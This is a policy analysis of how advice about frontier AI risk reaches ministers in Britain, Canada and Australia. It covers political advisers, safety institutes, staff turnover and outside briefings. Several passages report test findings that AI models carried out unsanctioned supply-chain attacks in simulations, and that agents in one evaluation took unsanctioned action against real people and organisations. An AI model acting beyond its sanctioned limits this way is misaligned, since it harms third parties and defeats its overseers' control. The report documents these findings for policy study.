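The share of respondents who thought advisers stopped advice from reaching ministers doubled but was still under a third, and slightly more disagreed than agreed. One respondent had worked in an office where the political adviser refused to let the minister see documents containing advice the adviser disliked. She also decided what form advice could take, for example an off-the-record oral briefing instead of a written one. If a warning about AI were given in an off-the-record briefing, there would be no record of whether the minister had heard it.

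Differences between the two surveys may exaggerate the trend. The response rate fell from 34% in 2005 to 10% in 2017, and people with a grievance may be keener to answer. The respondents also differed, because a government unit sent out the first survey and a professional association sent the second to its members. Managers in the top three tiers made up 87% of those who gave their position in 2005, but only 47% in 2017. Less experienced officials were more likely in 2005 to believe that advisers blocked advice, but seniority made little difference to the answers in 2017, so the change in the sample is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

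New Zealand's ministers also work in a different building from their departments, which makes it easier for an adviser to keep officials away. Australia has the same arrangement. In Ottawa, ministers' offices are inside the department's headquarters, so the New Zealand results probably apply more to Canberra than to Ottawa.

Advisers describe the relationship more warmly. For *Trust but verify*, Wilson (2016) sent a questionnaire to 64 senior political staff in Canada, and 34 answered. They generally said that they respected officials and got on well with them. People seldom tell a researcher that they hide documents from their boss, so these answers are weak evidence that advisers don't. Wilson's interviews were more revealing. One adviser said that when the civil service would not listen, political staff settled matters among themselves, which the adviser called "an end run around the civil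 service".

A leaked email from 2013 shows the same suspicion. In it, the Prime Minister's Office asked ministers' staff to prepare briefing binders for incoming ministers that listed "pet bureaucratic projects" to avoid and officials who could not take no for an answer. An official who kept warning about loss of control of AI would probably be put on such a list.

The evidence from Canadian officials is mixed. Two think tanks interviewed 42 senior leaders and surveyed 2,355 public servants during the pandemic, and Policy Options (2022), a Canadian policy magazine, reports that a decline in "fearless advice" was among their main worries. Political staff are only one of many reasons officials might hold back frank advice, though. Some of the officials Craft interviewed welcomed political advisers, and a senior official in the Privy Council Office told him that a separate channel for political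 advice made the job easier.

A 2012 study of British special advisers by a group at the London School of Economics concluded that officials can concentrate on expert advice when someone else handles the politics. Shaw and Eichbaum challenge that idea in *Bubbling up or cascading down*, using survey data from New Zealand. Maria Maley found that Australian political staff use informal authority from their ministers to negotiate policy with other ministers' offices, and that ministers value an adviser who filters officials' advice well.

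None of these studies follows a scientific finding through a minister's office. *The Advisors of Policy Makers* (Morestin, 2017) reviewed 70 documents on how advisers handle scientific knowledge in health policy, and found that most of the data was about departmental officials and very little was about ministers' own staff. Any claim about what political staff do with evidence on AI is therefore partly guesswork.

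### Are they gatekeepers?

The argument that political staff screen out unwelcome expertise has four premises: they control what reaches the minister, they cannot judge technical evidence, they have a motive to hold back politically damaging warnings, and nobody is likely to stop them. If all four are true, many warnings about AI will not reach the minister.

Political staff can plausibly control what advice reaches a minister. A former adviser to Stephen Harper, reviewing Craft's book in Policy Options, writes that even a junior policy adviser probably has more personal contact with politicians than the most senior public servants do. Staff have less control in London, where civil servants run the minister's private office. Political staff's closeness to the minister also helps officials, who told Craft that it was useful to check with them whether their work was still what the minister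 expected. If a team learns early that the minister is afraid of driving AI companies abroad, it can address that fear in its submission. Morestin quotes a British health official who wanted the minister's adviser to be able to call the evidence "credible and good", because the minister would listen to the adviser.

Wilson's figures support the premise about competence, at least for Canada in 2013. The usual reply is that the minister is not a scientist either, so a paper that political staff can't follow has a real fault. Political staff can also ask experts. Under Harper, the Prime Minister's Office began holding "four corners" meetings, where its staff discussed a single issue with the Privy Council Office, departmental officials and the minister's staff. One adviser valued them because they gave access to "the real experts", whose information otherwise came through non-specialists. Justin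 Trudeau's government kept the meetings, although a deputy minister complained to Wilson that they intruded on ministers' responsibility for their own departments.

A generalist could use a meeting like that to ask how uncertain METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is, but would have no reason to ask if the summary gave only the middle figure. A specialist would expect a range and look for it. The reply is therefore more convincing about unclear writing than about missing caveats, which are the bigger danger with AI.

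Political advisers usually lose their jobs when their ministers do, which gives them a reason to avoid a fight with a popular industry. It also gives them a reason to pass on bad news, because a minister surprised by a disaster may not last long. Craft (2017), in *Partisan advisers and political policy failure avoidance*, concluded from interviews in Canada that advisers help governments avoid political failures as they develop policy. A department that has spent years courting AI investment may also not want to hear about compulsory testing, and a political adviser can challenge it by bringing in an outside scientist.

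This works better when the harm is likely to come soon. An adviser can see that a cyberattack next spring would hurt the minister, and will probably make sure the minister knows about the hacking tests. Loss of control in ten years would fall to a different minister, so even an honest, hard-working adviser has much less self-interested reason to pass on the alignment finding.

Britain's rule against suppressing advice is hard to enforce, because ministers cannot complain about papers they do not know exist. Shaw and Eichbaum argue that it is easier for an adviser to keep advice off the minister's desk than to make a senior official rewrite it. They add that officials can resist, and that a minister who wants to hear different views is unlikely to keep an adviser who hides them. What looks like obstruction to an official may also be sensible management of the minister's workload, since there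 is little point in sending up a proposal that the government would never adopt. A former British adviser told Policy Unstuck, a newsletter about policy work, that new advisers should give less scrutiny to submissions from officials they trust and save their time for submissions that worry them.

This last reply is justified if the adviser knows what the minister thinks. If the minister has said there will be no new rules for AI companies, an adviser who sends back the submission on testing is carrying out that decision, but if the adviser is only guessing, the minister has not heard the warning. The analyst cannot tell which has happened, and surveying officials would not reveal it either. Even a clear instruction covers only what the minister knew at the time. A minister who ruled out regulation in January has not considered a test result from May, and an adviser with no technical training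 may not realise that the result is important enough to reopen the question.

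## Technical capacity inside departments

A political adviser who doubts a technical finding can ask the department to explain it, but will get a good answer only if somebody there understands it. Political scientists treat this expertise as part of policy capacity.

### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

Michael Howlett used the term "policy analytical capacity" in 2009 for the research a government can do or obtain, and its skill in applying methods such as statistics and modelling. *Policy capacity* (2015), by Xun Wu, M. Ramesh and Howlett, widened the idea to three kinds of skill. Analytical skill is working out what a policy would do, operational skill is organising people and money to carry it out, and political skill is winning and keeping support for it. Individuals, organisations and whole systems of government can each have these skills, which makes nine kinds of capacity.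 A safety institute could have excellent researchers but lack the computers to run their tests, or a minister who trusts the results.

In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined a firm's "absorptive capacity" as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Doing research helps a firm understand other people's research, and a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice what it is missing. If the same is true of governments, Canada and Australia cannot rely only on British test results, because understanding those results takes some of the knowledge needed to produce them.

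Technical capacity for advice on AI includes the separate abilities to produce technical findings, understand other people's findings, and turn either into advice that a minister can act on. A department can be good at producing findings and bad at giving advice. As an example of a technical finding, the AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other people rely on.

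If a department had run that test itself and had only its researchers to report it, they would give the minister the rate of attacks in each scenario, the test settings and a caveat about how closely simulations resemble real use. Even if all of this were correct, the minister would not know whether to stop departments using the model, press OpenAI for a fix, propose a law or wait for a second test. Researchers who have never written a submission may not know which of these options the minister has the power to take, or which the Treasury would oppose.

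A department with good brief-writers but no researchers has the opposite problem. It might send the minister three clear options without noticing that the attacks happened only in simulations. This mistake is harder to catch because the paper looks like any other good submission.

### The three institutes compared

All three governments now have an AI safety institute. The table shows the position in late 2026, with estimates where the official totals can't be converted exactly into yearly sums.

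| | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2024 | Early 2026 |
| Department that set it up | Science, Innovation and Technology | Innovation, Science and Economic Development | Industry, Science and Resources |
| Budget per year | About £67m (estimate), before the 2026 Budget | C$10m, probably C$20m with new money from 2026 | About A$7.5m (estimate) |
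| Technical staff | More than 100 | A departmental office, drawing on the National Research Council and outside scientists | Unclear |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes, with the companies' consent | Unclear for the institute; the national cyber agency has had access to Anthropic's Mythos | Unclear |
| Power to regulate or demand information | None | None | None |

The Government of Canada promised the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year (*Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). In June 2026, its *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* added C$50 million to expand the institute, including its evaluations of AI models. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) presented the strategy as a five-year programme, so the new money probably comes to another C$10 million a year.

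The New York Times put total government funding for the British institute at £360 million. If that covers the period from the institute's founding to spring 2029, when the government's current day-to-day spending plans end, the average is about £67 million a year. The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about US$10 million in 2026. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 set aside A$29.9 million for the Australian institute, or about A$7.5 million a year if the money is spread over four years.

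The British lead is growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget of 28 October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. Over three years that would be £40 million a year, an increase of more than half on the estimate above. The Prime Minister's Office later gave a figure of £500 million, but that also covers AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Quoting it as the sum for testing frontier AI overstates AISI's additional funding by a factor of about four.

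The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory has to use some company's models, and these are among the best, but much of its capacity will come from two companies whose products the government also tests.

A large budget does not guarantee access to the models. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported in 2024 that eight developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit to let the British institute test their models before launch, but that the institute then had trouble getting access. Access has since improved. The institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and in April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing.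 It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, which is very fast for a government. Developers could still refuse to give the institute access to future models.

Canada got access to Mythos later and by a different route. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported in June 2026 that access came through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The centre is a sensible choice for a model known for finding security flaws, but its job is defending networks, so evidence of misalignment would reach the AI minister only if someone there happened to look for it and recognised it.

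### Research inside or outside the department

C$27 million, more than half of the Canadian institute's original budget, went to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation outside government. According to The Logic, part of this money was to help Canada's three national AI institutes hire staff scientists. The National Research Council, a federal body, carries out the projects that the government directs. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) counts 13 such projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robotic automation and the risks of autonomous agents.

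By September 2026 the Canadian government was also putting C$150 million into Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says* (Global News, 2026). That is three times what it first gave the institute.

This lets Canada draw on some of the best researchers in the field without making them public servants, but much of what they learn stays in universities and laboratories. When a grant ends, the department may have a report but no one who can tell whether a new result contradicts it. Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests that Canada also needs researchers inside the department, even if their work is less impressive than Bengio's.

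The department's note is a small sample of what ministers receive. Officials wrote it to help the minister, Evan Solomon, explain in parliament why Canada had created the institute. In their suggested answer, they wrote that AI's power "can surface questions about risk and safety" but named no particular risk. The background pages describe projects, partners and meetings but include no test results. Such notes are meant to help ministers answer questions in parliament, so they are a poor guide to the advice Solomon gets in private. They do reach the minister, however, and Solomon would have learned from this one how many projects the institute had started, but very little about AI risk.

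Better evidence of demand for advice comes from 2026. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Solomon met OpenAI about its safety protocols. According to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, the government said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and give his office technical advice. This connects specialists directly to a minister, although it took a crisis to prompt it.

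Australia has the least experience of the three countries and relies most on the others' work. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, went there in 2025 to meet government leaders. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share research findings and work together on good practice in evaluation. Australia's industry department also has an agreement with Canada's. These arrangements save money and time, but Australian officials still need enough expertise to tell when a British finding doesn't apply to a system Australians use.

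### Hiring specialists on public pay

Public services pay by grade, and the grades were not designed for a profession in which companies offer packages worth millions. AISI therefore pays technical staff an allowance on top of the normal salary. In its 2025 advertisements, the top research grade had a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The total of £145,000 is the maximum for anyone below the senior leaders, according to The New York Times.

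The AI Security Institute's pay exception is generous by civil service standards, but its salaries are still far below what AI companies pay. Many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and some described the job as a "tour of duty". The institute also advertises substantial computing resources, priority access to leading models and a structure that lets it "operate like a startup". The approach seems to work, at least for recruitment. The institute had a little over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff.

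People who come from the industry may also bring a financial interest in it. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive", and the company's value has since multiplied many times over. A strict rule requiring such sales keeps some good candidates away, because few people can give up that much money, but without one a minister would have reason to wonder whose interests the advice served.

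Canada partly avoids the pay problem by using CIFAR, whose scientists are not on public service pay scales. This makes expertise easier to pay for but harder to keep in the department, where staff have to write the submissions to ministers.

### The translator between researchers and ministers

The AI Security Institute's job advertisement, *Strategy Lead*, describes the person who does that writing. The post is in a team of nine that serves an institute with more than 100 technical staff. The strategy lead will lead all advice to ministers on AI security that spans the institute's subjects, brief them for parliament and solve policy problems that hold up research. One recent example was reform of the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's anti-hacking law. The institute wants a "seasoned Whitehall operator" who can turn complex technical trends into advice.

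Candidates must be able to grasp technical material quickly and explain it accurately. They don't need a scientific background, and experience with research organisations or in a minister's private office is desirable but not required. The institute is relying on good officials to learn enough science from colleagues. This is reasonable when the researchers are close by and can correct a draft, but it works less well if the text changes during clearance and nobody shows them the final version.

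For the selection task, candidates write a ministerial briefing of no more than two pages on a topical AI issue. The institute encourages them to use AI, then asks which model they used and what they told it to do. The panel looks for clear explanation to non-experts, a sense of the political and security context, and a structure that suits senior decision-makers. It does not list accuracy among these criteria, though accuracy is one of the essential criteria for the job. An obvious improvement would be for one of the institute's researchers to mark the briefing for what it left out.

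The strategy lead's salary is £54,415 to £64,995, and new entrants should expect to start at the bottom of that range. A researcher on the top grade earns more than twice as much, because many officials can write submissions and few people can break through a leading chatbot's safeguards. But the minister may see nothing of the researcher's work except what the strategy lead puts in two pages, so appointing a poor strategy lead could waste much of that work.

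The strategy team also has to secure the political support the institute needs, and its lead is supposed to advocate the institute's position on security while working with other teams towards both security and growth. The person who decides how to word a warning therefore also has to keep ministers friendly to the institute, which could lead them to exaggerate the warning before a budget or soften it after one. The institute describes the team as a source of "friendly scrutiny" that keeps it honest about its impact, but the team has nine people and can't do much to scrutinise advice it wrote itself.

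Sometimes one person can hold both the technical and the advisory role. When Keir Starmer was prime minister, Leung advised him on AI while she was also the institute's chief technology officer, so a warning from the laboratory could reach him without a generalist summarising it first. But he was also hearing about the institute's work from one of the people who ran it, and such an arrangement lasts only as long as both people keep their jobs.

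### Skills in the rest of the public service

Specialists are scarce outside the institutes. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. It also cited a 2023 National Audit Office survey in which 70% of responding government bodies described a lack of skills as a barrier to adopting AI.

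The Australian National Audit Office reported in February 2025 that the country's tax office had 43 AI models in operation in May 2024 and had not completed data ethics assessments for about three-quarters of them. This was a failure of management as much as of skill, but the tax office is one of the Australian agencies with the most experience of data analysis.

Canada's national strategy gives figures on the general population, which are only loosely relevant to officials. Only 24% of Canadians report having had any AI training, and an international study ranked the country 44th of 47 for AI training and literacy. Public servants are probably better prepared than the general population.

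None of these numbers measures how well a department can judge a warning about frontier AI. Auditors mostly ask whether departments can buy, build and run AI systems for tasks such as answering letters or detecting fraud. A department could fill every data engineering vacancy and still have nobody who could explain METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. The shortages are still relevant because departments that can't fill ordinary digital posts are unlikely to have a spare specialist to read alignment research.

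### Does one institute make the others weaker?

The reasons for concentrating expertise in one institute are largely practical. Spreading a hundred researchers over twenty departments would put five in each, too few to build the tools for large tests or keep a company's unreleased model secure. Researchers also learn from one another, and good ones want to work with others. AI companies find it easier to trust one institute than twenty departments. The institute can then share what it makes. AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI.

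Critics of this approach can cite Cohen and Levinthal, who recognised that organisations often rely on a few gatekeepers to follow outside research and explain it to everyone else. But they warned that colleagues need some knowledge of their own to use the explanation. A health department that receives a paper from AISI on biological risk needs at least one person who can ask what the tests left out. If its managers assume that AISI is responsible for AI risk, they have less reason to hire that person, and a specialist who wants to work in government can probably earn more at AISI.

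An incident in the summer of 2026 lends this objection some support. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, and described changes to the security of its tests. AISI deserves credit for publishing this, but the government's main experts on testing AI were explaining what had gone wrong in their own test, and a minister would have had few places within government to get a second opinion.

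The National Cyber Security Centre could have assessed the security failure, but it is much harder to name a British government body outside AISI that could judge the explanation for the model's behaviour. Canada similarly has an established cyber agency and a small safety institute that depends heavily on outside researchers. The dependence is therefore greatest for questions about alignment, where experts disagree most and a second opinion would be most useful.

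Closing the institutes and scattering their staff would make this worse. A cheaper remedy would be to give a central agency a few people who can read the institute's work critically without repeating it. Even on AISI's top research grade, five of them would cost £725,000 a year in pay, a small sum next to the £120 million in the Budget. They would be hard to find, because the agency would be competing with AISI as well as the companies, and it would probably need its own exception to the pay rules.

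## Turnover among ministers, staff and officials

It takes time to train an official who can explain a result about AI, and more time to get a minister to understand it. Suppose an official briefs a minister on tests for misalignment, with a political adviser in the room, and the minister decides to wait for better evidence. A year later the evidence arrives. If all three are still in their jobs, a short note will do. If the minister has gone, the official has to start again with someone who may never have heard of misalignment. If all three have gone, perhaps nobody will realise that the department had been waiting for this evidence.

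Turnover can also give officials another chance to raise a warning. A new minister has not yet rejected their proposals, so they can bring back one that the previous minister turned down, provided at least one official remembers it.

### Ministers with the AI brief

The table lists the senior minister responsible for AI in each country since the start of 2023. Months in office are approximate. For ministers without an end date, the count runs to early December 2026, on the assumption that Solomon and Ayres are still in office.

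| Country | Minister | In post | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Michelle Donelan | February 2023 to July 2024 | 17 |
| | Peter Kyle | July 2024 to September 2025 | 14 |
| | Liz Kendall | September 2025 to July 2026 | 10 |
| | Kanishka Narayan | Since July 2026 | 4 |
| Canada | François-Philippe Champagne | January 2021 to March 2025 | 50 |
| | Anita Anand | March to May 2025 | 2 |
| | Evan Solomon | Since May 2025 | 19 |
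| Australia | Ed Husic | June 2022 to May 2025 | 35 |
| | Tim Ayres | Since May 2025 | 19 |

The three British technology secretaries lasted less than 14 months on average, and Chloe Smith filled in for about three months of Donelan's term while Donelan was on maternity leave. Champagne and Husic stayed much longer, but their jobs covered all of industry policy, and AI was a small part of that. Only one of the six changes in the table, from Donelan to Kyle, followed a change of governing party.

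Kyle left in a reshuffle that had nothing to do with AI. According to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), Keir Starmer had planned a minor reshuffle for September 2025. Then his deputy, Angela Rayner, resigned because she had underpaid tax on a property, and he ended up moving or removing 13 of the 27 ministers who attended cabinet. The technology department got new ministers in four of its five posts, and its permanent secretary was also fairly new.

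Narayan was one of the new arrivals, joining as junior minister for AI. When Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department in July 2026, he made Narayan the first British AI minister with a seat at cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). By then Narayan had worked on AI for ten months, so the government probably lost less knowledge when he took over from Kendall than the table suggests.

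### How long staff and officials stay

The best figures on political staff and officials are British, and they measure different things.

| Group | Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special advisers | 2010–14 | 72.7% stayed | Still in the same role a year later |
| Special advisers | 2015–20 | 35.5% stayed | Still in the same role a year later |
| Civil servants | 2023–24 | 12.7% left | Left the civil service or moved to another department |
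| Civil servants | 2024–25 | 8.9% left | Left the civil service or moved to another department |
| Civil servants | 2025–26 | 6.9% left | Left the civil service altogether |
| Treasury, Cabinet Office and some others | Published 2019 | About 25% left | Left the department within a year |

The figures for special advisers come from the Institute for Government's *Five things we learnt from 14 years of Conservative special advisers*. They are based on occasional official lists, so they miss anyone who joined and left between lists. The institute attributes part of the drop after 2015 to faster turnover among cabinet ministers. Of the 109 advisers in post in December 2019, 58 had joined the government within the past year, 21 had moved from a different government job, and 30 had been in the same job a year before (Institute for Government, 2020). The first two groups include people in newly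 created posts, so their total overstates how many jobs changed hands.

British advisers lose their jobs by law when their minister leaves the post. The Cabinet Office pays them severance, which they must repay if they are reappointed. It paid £3.1 million in the year of the 2024 election but only £0.2 million the following year, despite Starmer's large reshuffle, so most of the advisers affected probably found another government post quickly. But an adviser who follows a minister to the transport department, for example, can no longer help the AI team much.

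Canadian exempt staff lose their jobs 30 days after their minister leaves office, and Australian ministerial staff generally lose theirs when their minister leaves. Ministerial staff's jobs are therefore tied to their minister's tenure in all three countries, although the British percentages may not apply in Canada or Australia.

The Institute for Government warns against reading too much into the fall in turnover among officials from 12.7% to 8.9%, because recruitment freezes may have left people with fewer jobs to move to. The earlier figure was also unusually high. According to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*, it included a record 5.2% who moved between departments, probably because the government had just created three new ones. Some of those officials may have kept doing the same work in a new department.

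Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reported the 6.9% for 2025–26 as a five-year low. That figure excludes moves between departments, so it is not a further fall from 8.9%. None of the annual figures for the whole civil service includes moves within a department, and the government does not publish data on those moves. An official who moves from AI safety to broadband in the same department is therefore not counted as leaving, even though the AI team has lost them.

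That gap matters because policy officials change jobs often. The Institute for Government's *Moving on*, the 2019 report behind the last row of the table, found that managers across Whitehall stayed in post for less than two years. It also attributed some of the trouble with Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare reform, to changes of leadership. Sometimes the political staff outlast the officials. *Spads criticise rapid churn in civil service* (Aston, 2014) quotes a former adviser at the business department who saw five sets of private secretaries and three permanent secretaries in three and a half years, and who had become the department's institutional memory.

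### The chance that somebody remembers

Suppose the minister has a 0.4 probability of leaving within a year of the briefing, the adviser 0.5 and the official 0.25. If their departures are independent, the probability that all three are still in their jobs after a year is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.225, and the probability that all three have left is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05.

If the adviser always leaves with the minister but still has a total probability of leaving of 0.5, the adviser must stay with probability 5/6 when the minister stays. All three remain with probability 0.6 × 5/6 × 0.75 = 0.375, and nobody remains with probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. This link makes it more likely that all three remain, because most of the adviser's departures fall in years when the minister was leaving anyway. It also doubles the chance that nobody who remembers the briefing remains.

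Using real rates changes the result somewhat. The minister's rate is 0.48 (13 out of 27), which comes from one exceptionally large reshuffle but is close to the rate for British technology secretaries. The adviser's rate, based on 2015 to 2020, is 0.645. The official's rate is much less certain, so the table uses three values. The lowest is 8.9%, the rate for the whole civil service, and the middle one is the quarter of staff that the Treasury and Cabinet Office used to lose each year. The highest is 0.39, the yearly chance of leaving if officials stay two years on average and the risk is constant.

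| Chance of leaving: minister, adviser, official | All remain, independent | All remain, tied | Nobody remains, independent | Nobody remains, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.25 (illustration) | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 0.48, 0.645, 0.089 | 0.168 | 0.323 | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| 0.48, 0.645, 0.25 | 0.138 | 0.266 | 0.077 | 0.120 |
| 0.48, 0.645, 0.39 | 0.113 | 0.217 | 0.121 | 0.187 |

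The tied columns are closer to the British rules, though a new minister can choose to keep a predecessor's adviser who knows the subject. In the tied case, the chance that nobody remains is the minister's rate multiplied by the official's. Keeping advisers longer would therefore not reduce that chance unless they could outlast their ministers. Keeping officials longer, however, would reduce it substantially, from about 19% at the highest rate for officials to about 4% at the lowest.

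The easiest improvement is to have a second official at the briefing. If that person also leaves with probability 0.39, independently of the first, the 19% falls to about 7%. Reorganisations weaken this protection because they can move both officials at once. The calculation also assumes that anyone still in the job remembers the briefing, which is optimistic after a year of other paperwork.

### The prime minister's AI adviser

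The post of AI adviser to the British prime minister shows how much can depend on one person. Starmer appointed Jade Leung in August 2025. According to BusinessCloud, she had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and worked at OpenAI before joining AISI in October 2023. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she replaced Matt Clifford, who had left about two weeks earlier for personal reasons. Leung answered to both Starmer and Kyle. Kyle ceased to be technology secretary three weeks after her appointment was announced, and Starmer left office within a year.

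Leung stayed on under Burnham. She is not on the official list of special advisers for March 2026, so she was presumably a civil servant whose job did not end when Starmer's did. The new prime minister therefore had an adviser who knew the evidence and what his predecessor had heard about it.

It lasted about two months. On 23 September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up both of her full-time posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She was also AISI's chief technology officer, so her decision left two important posts to fill. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a team at the centre of government, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

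The government promised a new adviser "in due course". A month later, EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) relayed a Guardian report that Burnham was still looking for one. By early December there was no public sign of a successor. The post was therefore vacant when METR published its assessment of Anthropic and when AISI's directors wrote their letter to the prime minister.

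Burnham still had access to advice on AI, as that letter shows. He could consult Leung and the AI Taskforce, headed by Ollie Ilott, AISI's first director. But neither replaces a full-time adviser who sees the prime minister regularly and can tell him which of the week's AI papers to worry about. The job may also change. According to the Guardian, the new adviser would prepare for AI's effect on employment as well as advise on frontier AI and on AI in public services. If Burnham appoints a labour economist, he may still lack someone who can judge a research result about misalignment.

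### Expertise that moves with people

AISI depends on people bringing their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing leading technical people into government.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, is the best example of someone who gained expertise by moving between jobs. He was a special adviser at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, then worked on the campaign to leave the European Union and co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy. He sat on the Cabinet Office's board from 2020 to 2024. In 2023 he also became Rishi Sunak's AI adviser, a civil service job rather than a political one (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). In that post he led the work on the Bletchley Park summit and on setting up AISI.

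He left when Sunak lost the 2024 election and became a visiting fellow at Oxford. In March 2026 the Labour government hired him as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported his appointment as director in August. His official biography confirms the government posts and their dates.

De Zoete has seen AI policy from the prime minister's office, from outside government and from a department, under both main parties. Someone who had spent those years in one job would be less likely to know how a prime minister reads a warning. Still, he was out of the AI job for 20 months, and the government got his knowledge back because he wanted to return and ministers wanted him, which a government can't plan on. Trendall's publication asked whether the department had advertised the March post or considered anyone else, and the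 department said only that it had followed the rules.

Other officials have moved in a more dependable way, changing jobs often but continuing to work on AI. Ilott ran the domestic side of the prime minister's private office, then AISI, then AI policy for the whole technology department. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported his latest move. Nate Burnikell, who signed the November letter with de Zoete, was head of safety in the taskforce that became AISI and has since held several senior posts there.

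The effect of a move depends on whether the next job uses what the person learned in the last one, which turnover statistics don't record. Even when the next job does, the move leaves a gap in the old organisation. When Ilott left AISI in 2025, Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director and returned there in August 2026, so the institute has had three directors in three years.

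### Fixed terms, pay and handover notes

Fixing ministers' terms would take away the prime minister's power to choose a government, but officials' terms are easier to fix. The Foreign Office sets minimum terms for some roles and has one of the lowest turnover rates of any department. The Institute for Government thinks the minimum terms "may be helping". This is weak evidence, since diplomats differ from other officials in many ways, and the institute itself wants the government to evaluate the scheme. A minimum term would suit the two or three officials who brief ministers on AI risk, though it would not have kept Leung, who left for personal reasons.

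Pay is more obviously connected to turnover, because many officials have to change jobs to get a rise. Civil servants in digital and data jobs can already earn more each year in the same role if they perform well, and the Cabinet Office is considering this for senior officials, whose pay is 24% lower in real terms than in 2010. There is little evidence here too that higher pay makes people stay, though Civil Service World reported anecdotal evidence that a pay deal in June 2023 persuaded some officials to do so. AISI is too new for anyone to know how long its pay allowances will keep staff.

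Political staff have even less reason to stay. In *Labour's special advisers*, McAlary quotes Salma Shah, a former special adviser ("spad"), as saying "you go in a spad and you leave a spad". Higher pay might keep some of them longer, but not after their minister leaves.

Meanwhile, the government has been paying other officials to leave. According to Markson's figures, 2,690 left through voluntary exit schemes in 2025–26, more than four times as many as the year before. These schemes mainly target administrative work, but officials with rare technical skills have the most to gain from a payment to leave because they can most easily find another job. Departments could refuse applications from people they can't replace.

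Of these remedies, only handover notes still work when everybody has left. A useful note on the misalignment tests would record what the minister heard and decided, the reasons for the decision, and which new result should reopen the question. Most handover notes probably leave out the last item, because busy officials write about what is due next week. The case for handover notes rests more on common sense than on any measured effect, but they take only an afternoon to write.

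By convention, British ministers cannot see the advice that officials gave a previous government of another party. After the July 2024 election, Kyle could not read what Donelan had been told about AI risk, so he relied on new briefings from officials who remembered it.

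## Outside scientists, companies and campaigners

The convention that stopped Kyle from reading Donelan's papers does not bind anyone outside government. A company that had briefed Donelan about AI risk could brief Kyle a week later and repeat what it had told her, or omit anything it regretted saying. Outsiders also hold most of the evidence about frontier AI. The table shows the main ways they pass it on.

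| Route | Who controls the information | Who chooses the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting between a company and a minister | The company | Either side can ask, and the minister's office decides |
| Hiring or secondment from a company | The recruit, within any duty of secrecy to the old employer | The department |
| International scientific assessment | The authors, who rely mostly on published research | Governments nominate reviewers, and anyone can read the result |
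| Parliamentary committee | The witnesses | The committee, usually in public |
| Briefing by a campaign group | The group | The group, among politicians who agree to meet it |
| Press | Reporters and their sources | Editors |

### The routes in practice

Anthropic met Kyle every month in the first quarter of 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025), which draws on documents released under freedom of information law. The company had asked to see both Kyle and Starmer. Anthropic and Kyle discussed international summits, energy and the government's AI plans, and at one meeting Kyle explained to the company why the AI Safety Institute was becoming the AI Security Institute.

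Officials prepare ministers for these meetings. Britain's technology department, DSIT, which Burnham later abolished, released parts of its briefings for Kyle's meetings with technology companies (DSIT, 2025). A briefing helps a minister challenge a company only if officials know enough to suggest the right questions. A prime minister can also ring company heads directly, as Burnham did in November 2026.

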